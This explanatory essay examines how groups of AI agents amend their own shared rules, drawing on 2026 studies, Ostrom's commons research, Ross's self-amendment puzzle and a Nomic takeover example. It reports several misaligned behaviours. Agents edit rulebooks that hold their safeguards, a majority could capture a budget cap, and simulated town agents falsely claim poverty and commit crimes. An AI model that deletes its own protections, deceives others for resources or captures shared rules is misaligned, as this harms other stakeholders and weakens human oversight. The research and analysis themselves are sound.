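# Amendment Procedures for AI Agent Populations That Change Their Own Rules

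## How AI agents come to change their shared rules

An amendment procedure is the steps a group follows to change its own rules. It specifies who may propose a change, how the change is tested, how many members must agree, who can block it and what record is kept. States, churches and chess clubs have long had such procedures. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and software developers built them for groups of AI agents, which often work under shared written rules and in some systems can rewrite those rules.

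An AI agent here is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, running inside software that lets it take actions such as reading and writing files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages. In *Evolve as a Team*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this equipment the agent's scaffold, which includes its role instruction, its strategy for the task, its tools and its way of storing memories. Several agents that divide a job make up a multi-agent system. For example, one might plan, another search and another write, so that each has less text to keep track of than if a single agent did everything. The system also needs protocols that set when agents exchange information and hand over results, and some material that every agent can see, such as the list of members and the common rules.

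Most of these systems are teams with one owner and one goal. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes a looser group of agents that come from different vendors, share a building, and act for tenants, owners and operators whose interests partly conflict. Agents join and leave, and nobody can assume a common aim. Repairing a bad rule benefits everyone in a team, but in a mixed population the same edit can shift money or computing time from one party to another.

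### Text, configuration and code

A population's operating rules are the shared written rules, in text or code, that its agents work under. Usually they sit in a plain text file that every agent reads before it starts. This file matters because a language-model agent begins each session with no memory of the last one unless software reloads it. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the starting rule file for an AI personal assistant, includes a reminder that mental notes are lost at a restart but files survive. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) formally defines the text form, which it calls a constitution, as a set of rules in ordinary language, each with a short name, some guidance and a priority level. When several rules apply at once, agents follow the one with the highest priority.

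Other rules live in configuration files, which the surrounding software reads. In Hao and colleagues' Meta-Team system, each agent has a configuration file that names its underlying model and the tools it may use. An agent could misread a written instruction not to search the web, but if its configuration lists no search tool, it has none to call.

Agents can also write their rules as short programs, as five agents managing a simulated fishery do in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). A software checker tests each proposed law before the vote and returns faulty ones for revision. An adopted law can penalise an agent for catching too many fish, move resources between agents, or remove an agent from the group.

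Ghoroghi borrows the terms regimentation and enforcement from older research on multi-agent systems. Regimentation makes a violation impossible, while enforcement detects a violation and punishes it. The effect of an amendment therefore depends partly on the form of the rule it changes. If a rule in a text file is badly worded, the agents have to guess what its author meant and may guess well, but a badly written rule in code runs exactly as written.

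### Rulebooks that agents already amend

In the simplest arrangement, an agent edits its rules without a vote or any other procedure. OpenClaw's rule file, *AGENTS.md*, instructs the agent to update that file, its notes on tools or the relevant skill when it learns a lesson, and ends with an invitation to add rules of its own. These edits can change the agent's operating rules, because OpenClaw's documentation reserves *AGENTS.md* for those rules and puts voice and style in a separate file. The file's "red lines", which include bans on leaking private data and on running destructive commands without asking, appear directly below the instruction to edit.

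Polis Protocol, which Yehuda Levy released in 2026, has agents vote on a rule change before it takes effect. It is a folder of text files through which coding agents from different companies, such as Claude, Codex and Gemini, share a project. One file, CONSTITUTION.md, contains the protocol's rules. Any agent may propose a change to this file, and the others add responses to the proposal in which they agree, disagree, abstain or request changes. Once a simple majority of the active agents agree, the proposal moves to a folder of ratified amendments and the new text goes into the constitution. An agent counts as active if it has added an entry to the project's append-only log within the last 14 days.

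*I gave my AI agents a constitution*, by the software's author writing as Yehuda_LevS, describes the worked example that comes with the software. Three agents, Claude, Codex and Gemini, produce a bilingual newsletter, and a routing program assigns each task largely on past performance. Gemini is the best Spanish translator, but it has filed two trivial lessons, one of them about a date format. Their low scores reduce its average until the router starts sending translations to other agents. Codex proposes that lessons with an impact score below 3 should no longer influence routing. Claude and Gemini agree, the rule is adopted, and Gemini gets its translations back. This is thin evidence, because an example shipped with a product illustrates how the designer meant it to work, but it does show the kind of fault that rule-makers fail to foresee. Gemini also had an interest in the vote, since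 the new rule restored its own workload, and the majority requirement does not exclude interested voters.

Meta-Team amends its rules through review, without a vote. After each task, the software gives all the agents the submitted answer, the verdict and a record of the work. Each agent reviews its own conduct, and pairs of agents that exchanged messages review those messages together. Any agent may then suggest improvements to the team, and a chairman agent decides whether to change the membership or the shared constitution. Before a change takes effect, the software checks such things as formatting, the availability of tools and the budget.

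Hao and colleagues describe how one failure led to a new rule. A user asks which book in a spreadsheet they read most slowly, in words per day. The spreadsheet gives the dates, but a search agent has to look up each book's length online. For the lesser-known titles it finds only estimates, and it passes them on without saying so. The planning agent treats every figure as exact, and the team names the wrong book. In the review, the planner asks about one suspiciously high word count, and the searcher confirms that it was an estimate. The planner, who is also chairman, then adds a rule to the constitution that any value from outside must carry its source and a confidence level, and that agents must recheck low-confidence values before a critical calculation.

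Each agent had acted reasonably given the information it had, so no agent could have found the fault in its own log. This is a good reason to let the group that does the work revise the rules. But the reviewers also knew where to look because they had the correct answer, which most working groups never receive.

Designs differ in who may change the rules. Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, kept Meta-Team's basic cycle and varied the decision rule. In one version, every agent may propose changes, and a proposal fails only if opposing reviews outnumber supporting ones, so a proposal with no reviews passes. In another, the chairman alone proposes and decides. In a third, the chairman weighs teammates' reviews, and the chair then passes to the agent with the top score. *EvoTeam* (2026) uses a reviewing component that reads the record of a team's exchanges and creates,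 revises or removes rules about how its members interact. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), the agents of a simulated society receive their current constitution and figures on how the society has fared. They may then propose to add, modify or repeal rules, justifying each proposal, or leave the constitution unchanged.

### One hundred agents and Rule 12

In a hypothetical case, one hundred agents run by ten firms share a computing budget. Rule 12 of their rulebook caps how much of the budget each agent can use per day, so that no agent can use it up before the others have done their work. Some agents keep reaching the cap with jobs unfinished and seek to lift it.

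The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying fishers, irrigators and water companies in a similar position, where each drew on a shared source that it could help to exhaust. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), her Nobel lecture, defines a common-pool resource by two properties. What one user takes, another cannot have, and keeping users out is difficult. A computing budget fully has the first property but only weakly has the second, since an operator can cut off an agent far more easily than a village can fence a lake. Her terms therefore apply to the hundred agents better than her findings do, and each finding needs a separate argument that it holds for them.

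McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, describes the three levels into which Ostrom and her colleagues sorted decisions. Operational choices are practical decisions within the existing rules, such as an agent's decision to spend part of its daily allowance on a job. Collective choices set the rules and policies for those decisions. Constitutional choices determine how the group makes collective choices and who takes part in them.

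An amendment, meaning a deliberate change to the operating rules through a recognised procedure, can belong to either of the upper levels. A vote to raise the cap in Rule 12 is a collective choice. A vote to replace "one agent, one vote" with "one firm, one vote" is constitutional because it changes the amendment rule, which governs how other rules, and perhaps the amendment rule itself, may change. File names don't show which level a change belongs to. The clause about trivial lessons in Polis went into a file called CONSTITUTION.md, but in Ostrom's terms it was an ordinary collective choice about how to assign work. Because that file holds the whole protocol, the simple majority that can adjust a routing threshold can apparently also rewrite the majority requirement.

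McGinnis makes two observations that bear on Rule 12. The first is that people tend to cooperate more when the question is broad, such as how the group should make decisions, than when it touches their immediate interest, though opportunism never disappears. It is far from clear that agents share this tendency. An agent told to finish its firm's jobs today may bring that aim to both votes. The second is that people who do badly at one level may try to move the question to the next. Agents that cannot win a vote on the cap have a reason to reopen the question of who votes.

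The Ostrom school also distinguishes the rules on paper from the rules in use, which are the ones participants actually follow. Drift is a change in the rules in use that happens without a recognised amendment. For example, if the hundred agents came to ignore Rule 12 without voting on it, its text would stay the same, but it would no longer be a rule in use.

### The vocabulary of amendment

When an agent formally proposes a rule change, the rulebook may require a quorum, which is the minimum participation or the minimum number of approvals a vote needs to count. If the quorum is sixty voters and only forty agents vote, the rule stays the same whatever the result. The rulebook may also require a supermajority, a share of the votes above one half, such as two thirds. Debian, a volunteer software project, lets its developers amend its constitution only by a three-to-one majority.

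A change can still be stopped or delayed after the agents approve it. A human veto lets a designated person or panel stop a change before or after it takes effect. A timelock is an enforced wait between a change's approval and the time it takes effect, which gives that person or panel time to read what the agents have passed.

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change. A tier is a class of rules that share one amendment procedure. Ghoroghi makes entrenchment part of the definition of a constitution for agents. The constitution's rules must be harder to amend than lower rules and must govern how those lower rules change. They must also bind every agent admitted to the group, whoever built it, and be enforced by machinery separate from the agents. Few of the systems above come close to meeting this definition. Hwang and colleagues protect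 some parts of their teams' constitutions, including the mission and the "hard constraints", but only by instructing the chairman to preserve those sections.

Many of these devices have been tested most heavily in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are blockchain bodies whose members vote on changes to their code and funds. Keidar et al. (2025) contrast the usual DAO arrangement, in which voting power depends on how many digital tokens a member holds, with one in which each participant has a single vote and a supermajority of participants can amend the rules. The ten firms face a similar choice. If each agent has one vote, a firm with thirty agents has thirty votes and can gain more by starting more agents.

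### Too rigid or too loose

The case against fixed rules is strong. Hao and colleagues point out that failures in multi-agent systems arise during real work, so no specification written beforehand can prevent them all. According to Polis, when a bad rule stays in place, the team works around it and the document becomes "a polite fiction that no one follows". Waiting for the designer to publish a new version fixes the rule only as quickly as the designer notices the problem. On this view, the agents that run into a problem should be able to fix it.

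He also addresses the objection that agents will amend their rules into incoherence. He answers that every amendment goes on record and needs a majority, so several agents must independently find the current rule worse than the proposed one. This safeguard depends heavily on how independent the agents' judgments are. Three agents from three companies may supply something like separate judgments, but a hundred copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that the new rule is better.

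Friction is also an unreliable sign that a rule is wrong. The rule in the newsletter example was wrong, but a safeguard causes friction when it works. The cap in Rule 12 exists to restrain the agents that hit it, and those agents have the most reason to report that it gets in the way. Under a simple majority, firms that together run fifty-one of the agents could lift the cap, spend the shared budget by noon and leave the other forty-nine with nothing. This would be capture, in which a procedure meant for the whole group serves one part of it. Safeguards can also disappear without any such plan if successive agents each delete a line that has caused trouble and that no recent task has needed.

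Ghoroghi proposes to resolve this tension by setting how hard rules are to amend separately for each level, so that a group can easily revise what it must change and protect what must last. He adds that existing frameworks for governing agents can express such an arrangement but include no theory of which rules belong at which level. Rule 12 shows why sorting them is hard. The size of its cap, like the threshold in the newsletter project, was an initial guess that should be corrected with experience, but having a cap at all keeps one firm from spending everyone's budget. A rulebook could let an ordinary vote change the number and entrench the requirement to have a cap, but a majority could then set the number so high that it restrains nobody.

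## What groups gain and lose by writing their own rules

Sorting rules by how hard they are to amend assumes that agents should be amending rules at all. The ten firms that share a computing budget could leave Rule 12 to an engineer, or to a program that tries many caps in simulation and installs the best one. Whether the hundred agents would do better than either is partly an empirical question. The evidence on people goes back decades and is fairly strong, but the evidence on agents is mixed and mostly from 2026.

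### Fishers, irrigators and their rules

Until the 1980s, many scholars presumed that the users of a forest or fishery could not organise to manage it themselves. They recommended government control or private ownership, as Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás recount in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University gathered case studies of communities that had managed such resources for a long time and looked for rules the communities shared. They found no common set of specific rules, but they did find more general similarities, which Ostrom set out in 1990 as eight design principles.

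In a community that meets all eight criteria, everyone knows who may use the resource and what its boundaries are. The rules suit local conditions, and members who take more also contribute more. Most people bound by the rules can take part in changing them. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences. Members have a quick, cheap way to settle disputes, and the government leaves them free to organise. If the resource is part of a larger system, small organisations are part of larger ones.

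Ostrom argued that users should be able to change the rules because people who deal with the resource and with each other every day can keep adapting the rules to local circumstances. Her principle covers only operational rules, such as the size of a catch or of the cap in Rule 12. It does not cover the rules for voting or specify how the group decides.

Cox and his co-authors tested the principles against later research. They scored 91 studies from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork. They also coded 77 cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. A case supported a principle if the principle was present and the community succeeded, or if it was absent and the community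 failed. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones.

This is an association, and causation could partly run the other way, since a community that is doing well can more easily support meetings and monitors. The coders also relied on the original researchers' judgments, and many case reports did not mention every principle. Still, the pattern held across forests, fisheries, irrigation and pasture.

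Laboratory experiments come closer to showing cause. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) challenged the assumption that people keep promises to each other only if an outside authority enforces them. Groups of eight repeatedly divided tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return fell as the group put more into it. When players had many tokens and could not talk, they earned about 21% of the greatest possible gain from the shared investment. One chance to talk raised this to about 55%, and repeated chances to about 73%.

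Fines worked much better when groups discussed and chose them than when the experimenters imposed them. When fines were imposed and discussion wasn't allowed, players used them so freely that only about 9% of the possible gain remained after costs. Groups that talked once and then chose to have fines kept about 90%, compared with about 56% for groups that talked and decided against them. Because the groups made this choice themselves, those that chose fines may have been more willing to cooperate from the start. Still, the results suggest that a penalty does more good when the people subject to it have discussed and accepted it.

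The advantage of local knowledge plausibly carries over to agents, because the agents that hit a bad rule have logged the details of the failure. The advantage of commitment is much less certain. Ostrom's principles work by building trust among people who adopt norms and remember how others treated them. An agent mostly follows a rule because it is in its instructions, so it may make no difference whether the agent voted for it. The loss from a bad cap also falls on the agent's firm, whereas a fisher who votes for a bad quota goes home with less fish.

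### Searching for rules by trial and error

The main alternative to letting agents govern themselves is to have software find good rules before they start work. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* introduced a method for this in February 2026. The search starts with a simple rulebook and simulates agents following it. A program scores the outcome, and a language model edits the rules using the score and a log of what the agents did. This cycle repeats for up to 30 rounds.

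The search keeps three separate populations of ten rulebooks each. Most new rulebooks are edits of high scorers, but some start from a randomly chosen one so that the search does not settle too early. Every five rounds, the search copies the top fifth of each population to the others. Multiple populations seem to help. Three searches with a single population reached best scores of 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, while two searches with three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530.

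These scores come from a small grid on which six agents in two teams gather wood, stone and gems for building projects. Every ten turns, a program called the Overseer removes the agent that has contributed least. The score combines three quantities that each run from 0 to 1:

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is productivity, V is the share of agents that survive and C is the amount of conflict. Since the Overseer removes four of the six agents over 40 turns, the highest possible score is 0.6. A set of three rules, that agents be helpful, harmless and honest, scored 0.249 on average. Given a full description of the game, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a rulebook in one attempt that scored 0.332. The best evolved rulebook scored 0.556.

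The evolved rules are very specific. The first requires agents to immediately deposit any item they are carrying that their team needs, and another lets them broadcast only about rich finds. Under the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules, agents spent 62% of their actions on messages and other social acts, often announcing that they meant to help. Under the evolved rules, they spent less than 1%. Because every agent followed the same precise instructions, each could predict what its teammates would do without asking.

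### Evolved rules against voted rules

Three months later, *Internal vs. External* compared rules from this search with rules that agents vote in for themselves. The researchers used six copies of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, in three settings: a longer version of the grid game, a public goods game, and a market in which traders with private goals swap goods in pairs. In each round of the public goods game, every player receives ten tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool, which is multiplied and then split equally.

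In each setting, some groups played without a rulebook, some played under fixed evolved rules, and some started with a blank rulebook that they could amend every ten turns. Each agent in the amending groups could propose two changes at a time, and a change passed if it won a simple majority of the votes cast. Each combination of setting and rulebook condition was run ten times, for a total of 90 runs. Another 90 runs varied the multiplier in the public goods game.

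Evolved rules had clearly the highest scores in the two settings that depend on collective effort. They averaged 0.458 on the grid, against 0.319 for voted rules, and 0.472 against 0.376 in the public goods game. On the grid, voted rules were not reliably better than no rules. In the market, evolved rules, voted rules and no rules scored about the same. A good trade depends on what the other party privately wants, so there may be no general rule that helps.

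The result changed when the researchers altered the payoffs. If six players each contribute 10 tokens, the usual multiplier of 1.5 turns the 60 tokens into 90, and each player gets 15 back. A multiplier of 0.75 shrinks the 60 tokens to 45, and each player gets 7.5 back, less than the 10 it could have kept. The evolved rulebook still required everyone to contribute 10 tokens every round.

| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
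|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

When the multiplier fell to 0.75, the evolved rules went from best to worst. Their score barely changed, but only because the researchers measured productivity against what full contribution would earn at the same multiplier. A fully cooperative group earned half as many tokens as before.

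Groups without rules also overtook the evolved rulebook, scoring 0.513, and voting added only 0.023 to that. The researchers credit voted rules with following the incentives, but most of the adjustment to the change came from agents responding to the payoffs. The study is better evidence against keeping an outdated fixed rule than for the amendments agents write.

In the middle row, where the multiplier is 1, groups without rules scored clearly lower than groups with evolved ones. This is odd because contributing at that multiplier only moves tokens between players, so groups should end up about equally rich whatever their rules. Something besides the level of contributions must have reduced the wealth of the groups without rules, and it may also explain part of the evolved rules' lead at a multiplier of 1.5.

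The comparison also favored the search, which had 30 rounds of revision and instructions that included the scoring formula. The agents had four rounds of voting in the public goods game and eight on the grid, and were asked only in general terms to improve survival and productivity. The researchers had also switched off the debate stage, so agents could exchange messages during play but voted on proposals without first discussing them. In the 1992 experiments with people, talking helped most. It is still unknown how well agents would do with more attempts, a clear target and time for debate.

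### Penalties with nobody to impose them

None of the thirty amending groups adopted a rule requiring agents to punish each other at their own expense. The evolved rulebook for the public goods game included one, which required players to spend a token on punishing anyone who had contributed less than ten. Players could already do this, and each token spent took three from the target. The researchers conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to make rules that punish its own members, and that this explains much of the difference in performance.

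Their own data point to a different explanation, which is that the agents were willing to penalise each other but wrote penalties that nothing in the system could carry out. By their count, 29 of the 30 groups adopted some kind of penalty. One group on the grid cut the resource share of agents that missed a contribution target, assigned them a mentor and made the Overseer responsible for applying these measures. But the Overseer was a simple program that removed the lowest contributor, and it could not read the rule or carry it out.

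Punishment may not explain the evolved rules' advantage. No player spent any punishment tokens in the public goods runs, under any set of rules. The threat of punishment may have led players to contribute, or the instruction to contribute ten tokens may have been enough by itself. Running the evolved rules again without the punishment rule would help separate these explanations.

For Rule 12, agents need to know which penalties the software can apply. If they vote to halve the allowance of any agent that exceeds the cap, but no program enforces that clause, compliance with the cap is voluntary. The groups in the 1992 experiments did not have this problem because the experimenters collected the fines.

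### Teams that promote their best member

Voting on rules from scratch is a hard test, since most working teams start with rules and revise them. Hwang and colleagues studied such teams doing web research, working on large codebases and answering questions about documents. After each batch of tasks, agents updated their own instructions, skills or memories, and the team could revise its roles and its constitution. The old and new versions of the team then attempted the same 20 problems, and the software undid the team's changes if the new version did clearly worse.

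Revision by itself, in which teams kept every proposed change that passed the 20-problem check, achieved little. It added at most 4.3 percentage points in 23 of the 27 combinations of team, task and learning method, and in 11 of those 23 it lowered the score. The researchers also tested three other decision rules: review by all members, the chairman alone, and competition for the chair. The best of these beat simple revision in 24 of the 27 combinations.

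That figure is less impressive than it looks. If the way of deciding made no difference, the best of three results would still beat a fourth about three times in four, or in roughly 20 of the 27 combinations. The researchers also ran each revision process only once, so luck could account for some of the largest gains.

One web research team had a weak model as chairman and a strong model in charge of searching. Under competition, the strong model became chairman and did most of the work alone, and the team's success rate rose to 74%, compared with 52% under simple revision. The same strong model reached only 49% when it learned by itself, so it apparently gained something from working in a team. On the document questions, competition put a weak model in charge, and the team scored 15%, compared with 21.5% under simple revision. In a coding team of only strong models, a chairman deciding alone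 removed the developer and had the planner write the code. The team's score rose from 63% before any revision to 87%.

In both successes, the agents' changes to their own rules ended with one agent doing nearly all the work. That should suit a company that owns the whole team, but it would not suit the ten firms, because each needs its own agents to finish its own work. A rule that gives the budget to the most capable agent would leave nine firms paying for the tenth firm's work.

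### Five towns with a constitution

Agents with separate interests had more time to govern themselves in a simulation by the company Emergence AI. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns of ten agents each, which ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. The agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it ran out. The rules forbade stealing, punching other agents and setting fire to buildings, but the agents were able to do all three.

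Each town began with the same five-article constitution, which was not final, according to its first article. Any agent could propose an amendment at the town hall, and it passed if at least 70% of all agents voted for it, with the proposer counted as a yes. A separate AI system, the Town Hall Administrator, then carried out the decision. Successful proposals could add articles, create tools, redistribute credits or remove an agent.

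The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own report on the towns. They cover one representative run of each.

| Town | Articles added | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 32 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 12 | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 15 | 3 | 352 |
| Grok | 0 | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The Claude town passed twelve measures on its first day, including a tax on inactivity and a requirement that public research claims be testable. Over the whole run, its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of those votes were in favour. Emergence AI calls this a rubber-stamp dynamic. The figure probably exaggerates the agreement, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides the proposer supported it. An agent that arrived later to vote no would not be counted. Even so, the rate is remarkable for agents instructed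 to weigh the pros and cons and not to vote for everything.

The two towns that added no articles both died out, but this doesn't establish that writing rules helps agents survive, because each of the four single-model towns ran on a different model. A model that is good at surviving may also be more inclined to write rules. The Grok agents were all dead within about four days, which left them little time to add articles. The Gemini town added twelve articles while its crime total kept climbing. To find out what amendment contributed, the company would have needed a second Claude town with a constitution that nobody could change.

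Counting articles also does not show whether anyone obeyed them. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the record of credits and found 18 false claims of poverty in the Claude town, more than in any other. Agents with credits to spare had told their neighbours they had none and were about to shut down. In the mixed town, the agents voted to create a new member called Lux. The administrator marked the proposal as implemented, and the survivors drew up a welcome protocol and wrote Lux a letter, but Lux never appeared.

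The violence is a poor guide to how agents would behave at work, since the design encouraged it. The "conflict mediator" had instructions to manufacture conflict, with physical confrontation as one suggested method, and another agent had instructions in its role description to take what it could. All four models were also inexpensive, because the company wanted to limit the cost of a long run.

Of the five towns, the mixed town is the closest to the ten firms' situation. It had the most votes and proposals, and its approval rate was close to 55%, below which the researchers suspect gridlock. Agents built on different models disagreed far more than ten copies of Claude did. That disagreement makes rules harder to pass but each agreement more informative.

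### A designed rulebook that agents then amend

*Internal vs. External* suggests combining the two approaches, with a search supplying the starting rulebook and the agents amending it as conditions change. The paper does not test this combination. Each of its groups also played its whole game under a single multiplier, so no group had to deal with a rule that had worked well and then stopped working.

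Suppose six agents start with the evolved rules and the multiplier drops from 1.5 to 0.75 halfway through. The agents can see the new multiplier, and agents without rules did well under it in the reported results, so they would probably recognise that contributing ten tokens is no longer worthwhile. With a vote every ten rounds, they could repeal the rule requiring it fairly soon.

But the same agents could amend the rules before anything had changed, while the evolved rulebook was still much better than the rules they wrote for themselves. The amending group with the highest score in the main public goods comparison had limited contributions to a tenth of a player's wealth per round. If a majority added that clause to the evolved rulebook, the clause would undo the rule that made the group rich. The punishment rule would be another likely target, since it had never been used and would look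 like clutter. The evolved rules also depend on each other through their order of priority, so removing one can change how often another applies.

Hwang and colleagues' teams come closest to a test because they started with a written constitution and then revised it. Simple revision brought small and uneven gains, which is not encouraging. However, people had written the starting rules without any search, the incentives stayed the same, and the agents were changing their own instructions or memories at the same time. The five towns also began with a designed constitution, but none kept it unchanged for comparison.

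A more cautious version would let agents vote to reopen a rule but not write its replacement. A new search, run under current conditions, would produce the replacement, and the agents would accept or reject it. This would use the agents' knowledge of when a rule is failing without relying on their drafting, which has been weaker so far. The approach would depend heavily on the simulation, because a search can only find rules that suit the world it runs in.

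These studies all used small groups, with six agents running on one model in the two studies of evolved rules and ten agents in each of the towns. Their games also had a score or a death count, so the researchers could tell whether a rule had helped. One hundred agents from ten firms would have no agreed score, and a change that helped one firm could harm another. A useful trial would cut such a population's shared budget halfway through. Some groups would have to keep a cap found by search, some could amend it, and some would start without one. The researchers would need to record which rules the agents removed as well as how much work they finished, since a group could raise its output for a week by deleting a protection it had not yet needed.

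## Rules that govern their own change

Agents that amend their own rules need a rule for how amendments pass, and someone will eventually want to amend that rule too. In Polis, a simple majority can apparently do so. Philosophers of law have argued since the 1950s over whether a rule can sensibly be used to amend itself, though most people see nothing odd in it. The debate raises a practical question about who or what fixes the highest rule.

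### Ross's puzzle

Suppose that under Rule 30 of the hundred agents' rulebook, a change is valid if and only if at least 67 agents approve it. Seventy agents then vote to replace 67 with 51. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross treated a vote like this as a deduction, which Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out step by step. For Rule 30 it runs:

1. A change is valid if and only if at least 67 agents approve it (the old Rule 30).
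2. At least 67 agents have approved the new Rule 30.
3. Therefore the new Rule 30 is valid, and a change is valid if and only if at least 51 agents approve it.

A change with 55 votes fails under line 1 but passes under line 3, so the conclusion (line 3) contradicts a premise (line 1). This cannot happen in a valid deduction from consistent premises. Ross therefore concluded that a rule cannot validly authorise its own replacement by a conflicting rule. Rewording Rule 30 without changing its effect would not create this contradiction.

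Ross's argument, as Suber reconstructs it, is that the new version of a rule has only the authority the old version gives it. The old version must therefore be a premise when it produces the new one, and at that point the two contradict each other. This is Ross's answer to the objection that the two versions are never in force together.

The legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin made the reply about time more precise. He argued that the old clause governs changes to the constitution as it stood before the vote, and the new clause governs changes to the constitution as it stands afterwards, so they concern different things. Ratti (2019), in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, objects that this assumes the new clause has replaced the old one. Without an express repeal, or a general rule that later clauses prevail, both clauses belong to the later constitution and contradict each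 other. A designer can prevent this by requiring every amendment to name the text it replaces.

Even then, the old and new rules may overlap. In 1968 Georgia's voters ratified a new state constitution and several amendments to the old one at the same election, and the amendments carried over into the new text. Suber cites this as a case of two amending clauses operating at once in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, the 1990 book that includes his chapter. Agents could easily end up in a similar position, since an agent that loaded the rulebook before a change may keep following the old text until it reloads.

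### What logic settles and what acceptance settles

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected the idea that lawmaking is deduction. Enacting a rule is an action, so it is unclear why a principle about valid inference should apply to it. Hart also answered Ross's separate claim that a sentence about itself has no meaning. Asking which statement "this statement is false" refers to only produces the same words again. But an amendment rule also covers the rest of the rulebook, so a reader can tell what it is about.

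Hart also held that basic legal rules bind people because officials and citizens treat them as law. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) notes how this theory differs from the reply about logic. On this theory, a new top rule is valid if people accept it, whether or not the old rule could have produced it.

In *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, Suber argues that legal authority can come from acceptance. If every rule needed an earlier valid rule to authorise it, each would need an endless series of earlier rules. No rule has one, so no law would be valid. Authority must therefore have some source other than inference from earlier rules. If that source is acceptance, a new clause may contradict the old one and still be law.

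His evidence comes from American states. By January 1981, 35 of the 50 had directly amended the amending clause of their current constitution. If replacing a whole constitution under the old clause also counts as self-amendment, only Arizona, Wisconsin and Wyoming had never done it. No court had struck down any of these changes, but nobody had ever asked a court to do so on Ross's grounds, so the record is weaker evidence than a ruling would be. Still, opponents of these amendments had every incentive to use the argument if they thought it would work.

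Ross's logic is still valid. Nobody can deduce a rule that requires 51 votes from a rule that requires 67, and Suber concedes this. But Ross also assumes that a rule becomes law only as the conclusion of a deduction. That is a claim about law, and the practice of the states counts against it. The inference from "the agents followed the procedure" to "the new rule binds them" depends on acceptance.

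A program can change its own voting threshold without contradiction. It reads the current threshold of 67, counts 70 votes and replaces the threshold with 51. The two values don't conflict because they apply at different times. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* that the apparent paradox of systems that modify themselves becomes a process once the description includes time.

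Ross's own solution was to propose an unwritten and unchangeable rule above every constitution, which tells people to obey the current authority until it names a successor, and then to obey the successor. Suber finds this "comical and unscientific", because a logician's need for such a rule is no evidence that legal systems contain one. Software, though, often does have something very like it. Agents can rewrite their rule file as often as they like, but the loader, which reads the file before each session, will keep loading whatever it contains unless the agents can edit the loader too.

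### Taking over a game of Nomic

Suber also designed a game, Nomic, in which changing the rules is a move. *Scientific American* published an early version in 1982, and people have played it since, joined more recently by language models. It starts with 29 rules, of which Rules 101 to 116 are "immutable" and Rules 201 to 213 are "mutable". To change an immutable rule, players must first vote to make it mutable, which Suber calls transmutation, and can then amend or repeal it. If a mutable rule conflicts with an immutable one, the mutable rule is void.

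Players can change even Rule 101, which requires them to obey the rules. A German philosopher wrote to Suber that the rule belonged in a truly unchangeable shell outside the game. Suber had included it so that players could amend it, and he writes that "they deserve what they get" if they do.

On each turn, a player must propose one rule change, put it to a vote and then throw a die for points. Every player must cast one vote. For the first two rounds, a change needs unanimous approval. After that, a simple majority is enough, unless the players have amended the voting rule. Making an immutable rule mutable still requires unanimous approval.

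Suber chose unanimity at the start as a kind of social contract, so that nobody can be overruled before agreeing to take that risk. The automatic switch to majority rule after two rounds weakens this protection. Keeping unanimity requires amending the voting rule during those rounds, which itself takes a unanimous vote, so a single opponent can block the amendment.

The rules allow one player to take permanent control. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve play in that order. The first three are teammates, and the rules allow them to plan together.

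| Turn | Proposal | Vote | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana: make Rule 109 mutable | 5–0 | Transmutation still needs unanimity, but Rule 109, which requires it, has lost its own protection |
| 2–10 | Small changes to scoring | 5–0 each | After turn 10, a simple majority can pass changes |
| 11 | Ana: amend Rule 207 to give Ana ten votes and everyone else one | 3–2 | Ana has ten of the fourteen votes |
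| 12 | Ben: amend Rule 203 so that a change needs at least ten votes | 12–2 | Ana alone can pass a change, and the other four together cannot |
| 16 | Ana: repeal the old Rule 109 | 10–4 | Ana alone can make any remaining immutable rule mutable, then rewrite it |

By turn 16 even Ben and Cal have changed their minds, but it is too late, because the team needed its majority for only two turns. Dee and Eve each get 10 points when they vote against a proposal that passes, but they can't veto it. Players can't skip turns, so the other four must keep making proposals, and each loses 10 points whenever Ana rejects one of theirs.

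The vote on turn 1 probably looked harmless because it did not change the wording of Rule 109. Without that vote, Ana would still have gained control of the mutable rules, but any other player could have blocked changes to all sixteen immutable rules.

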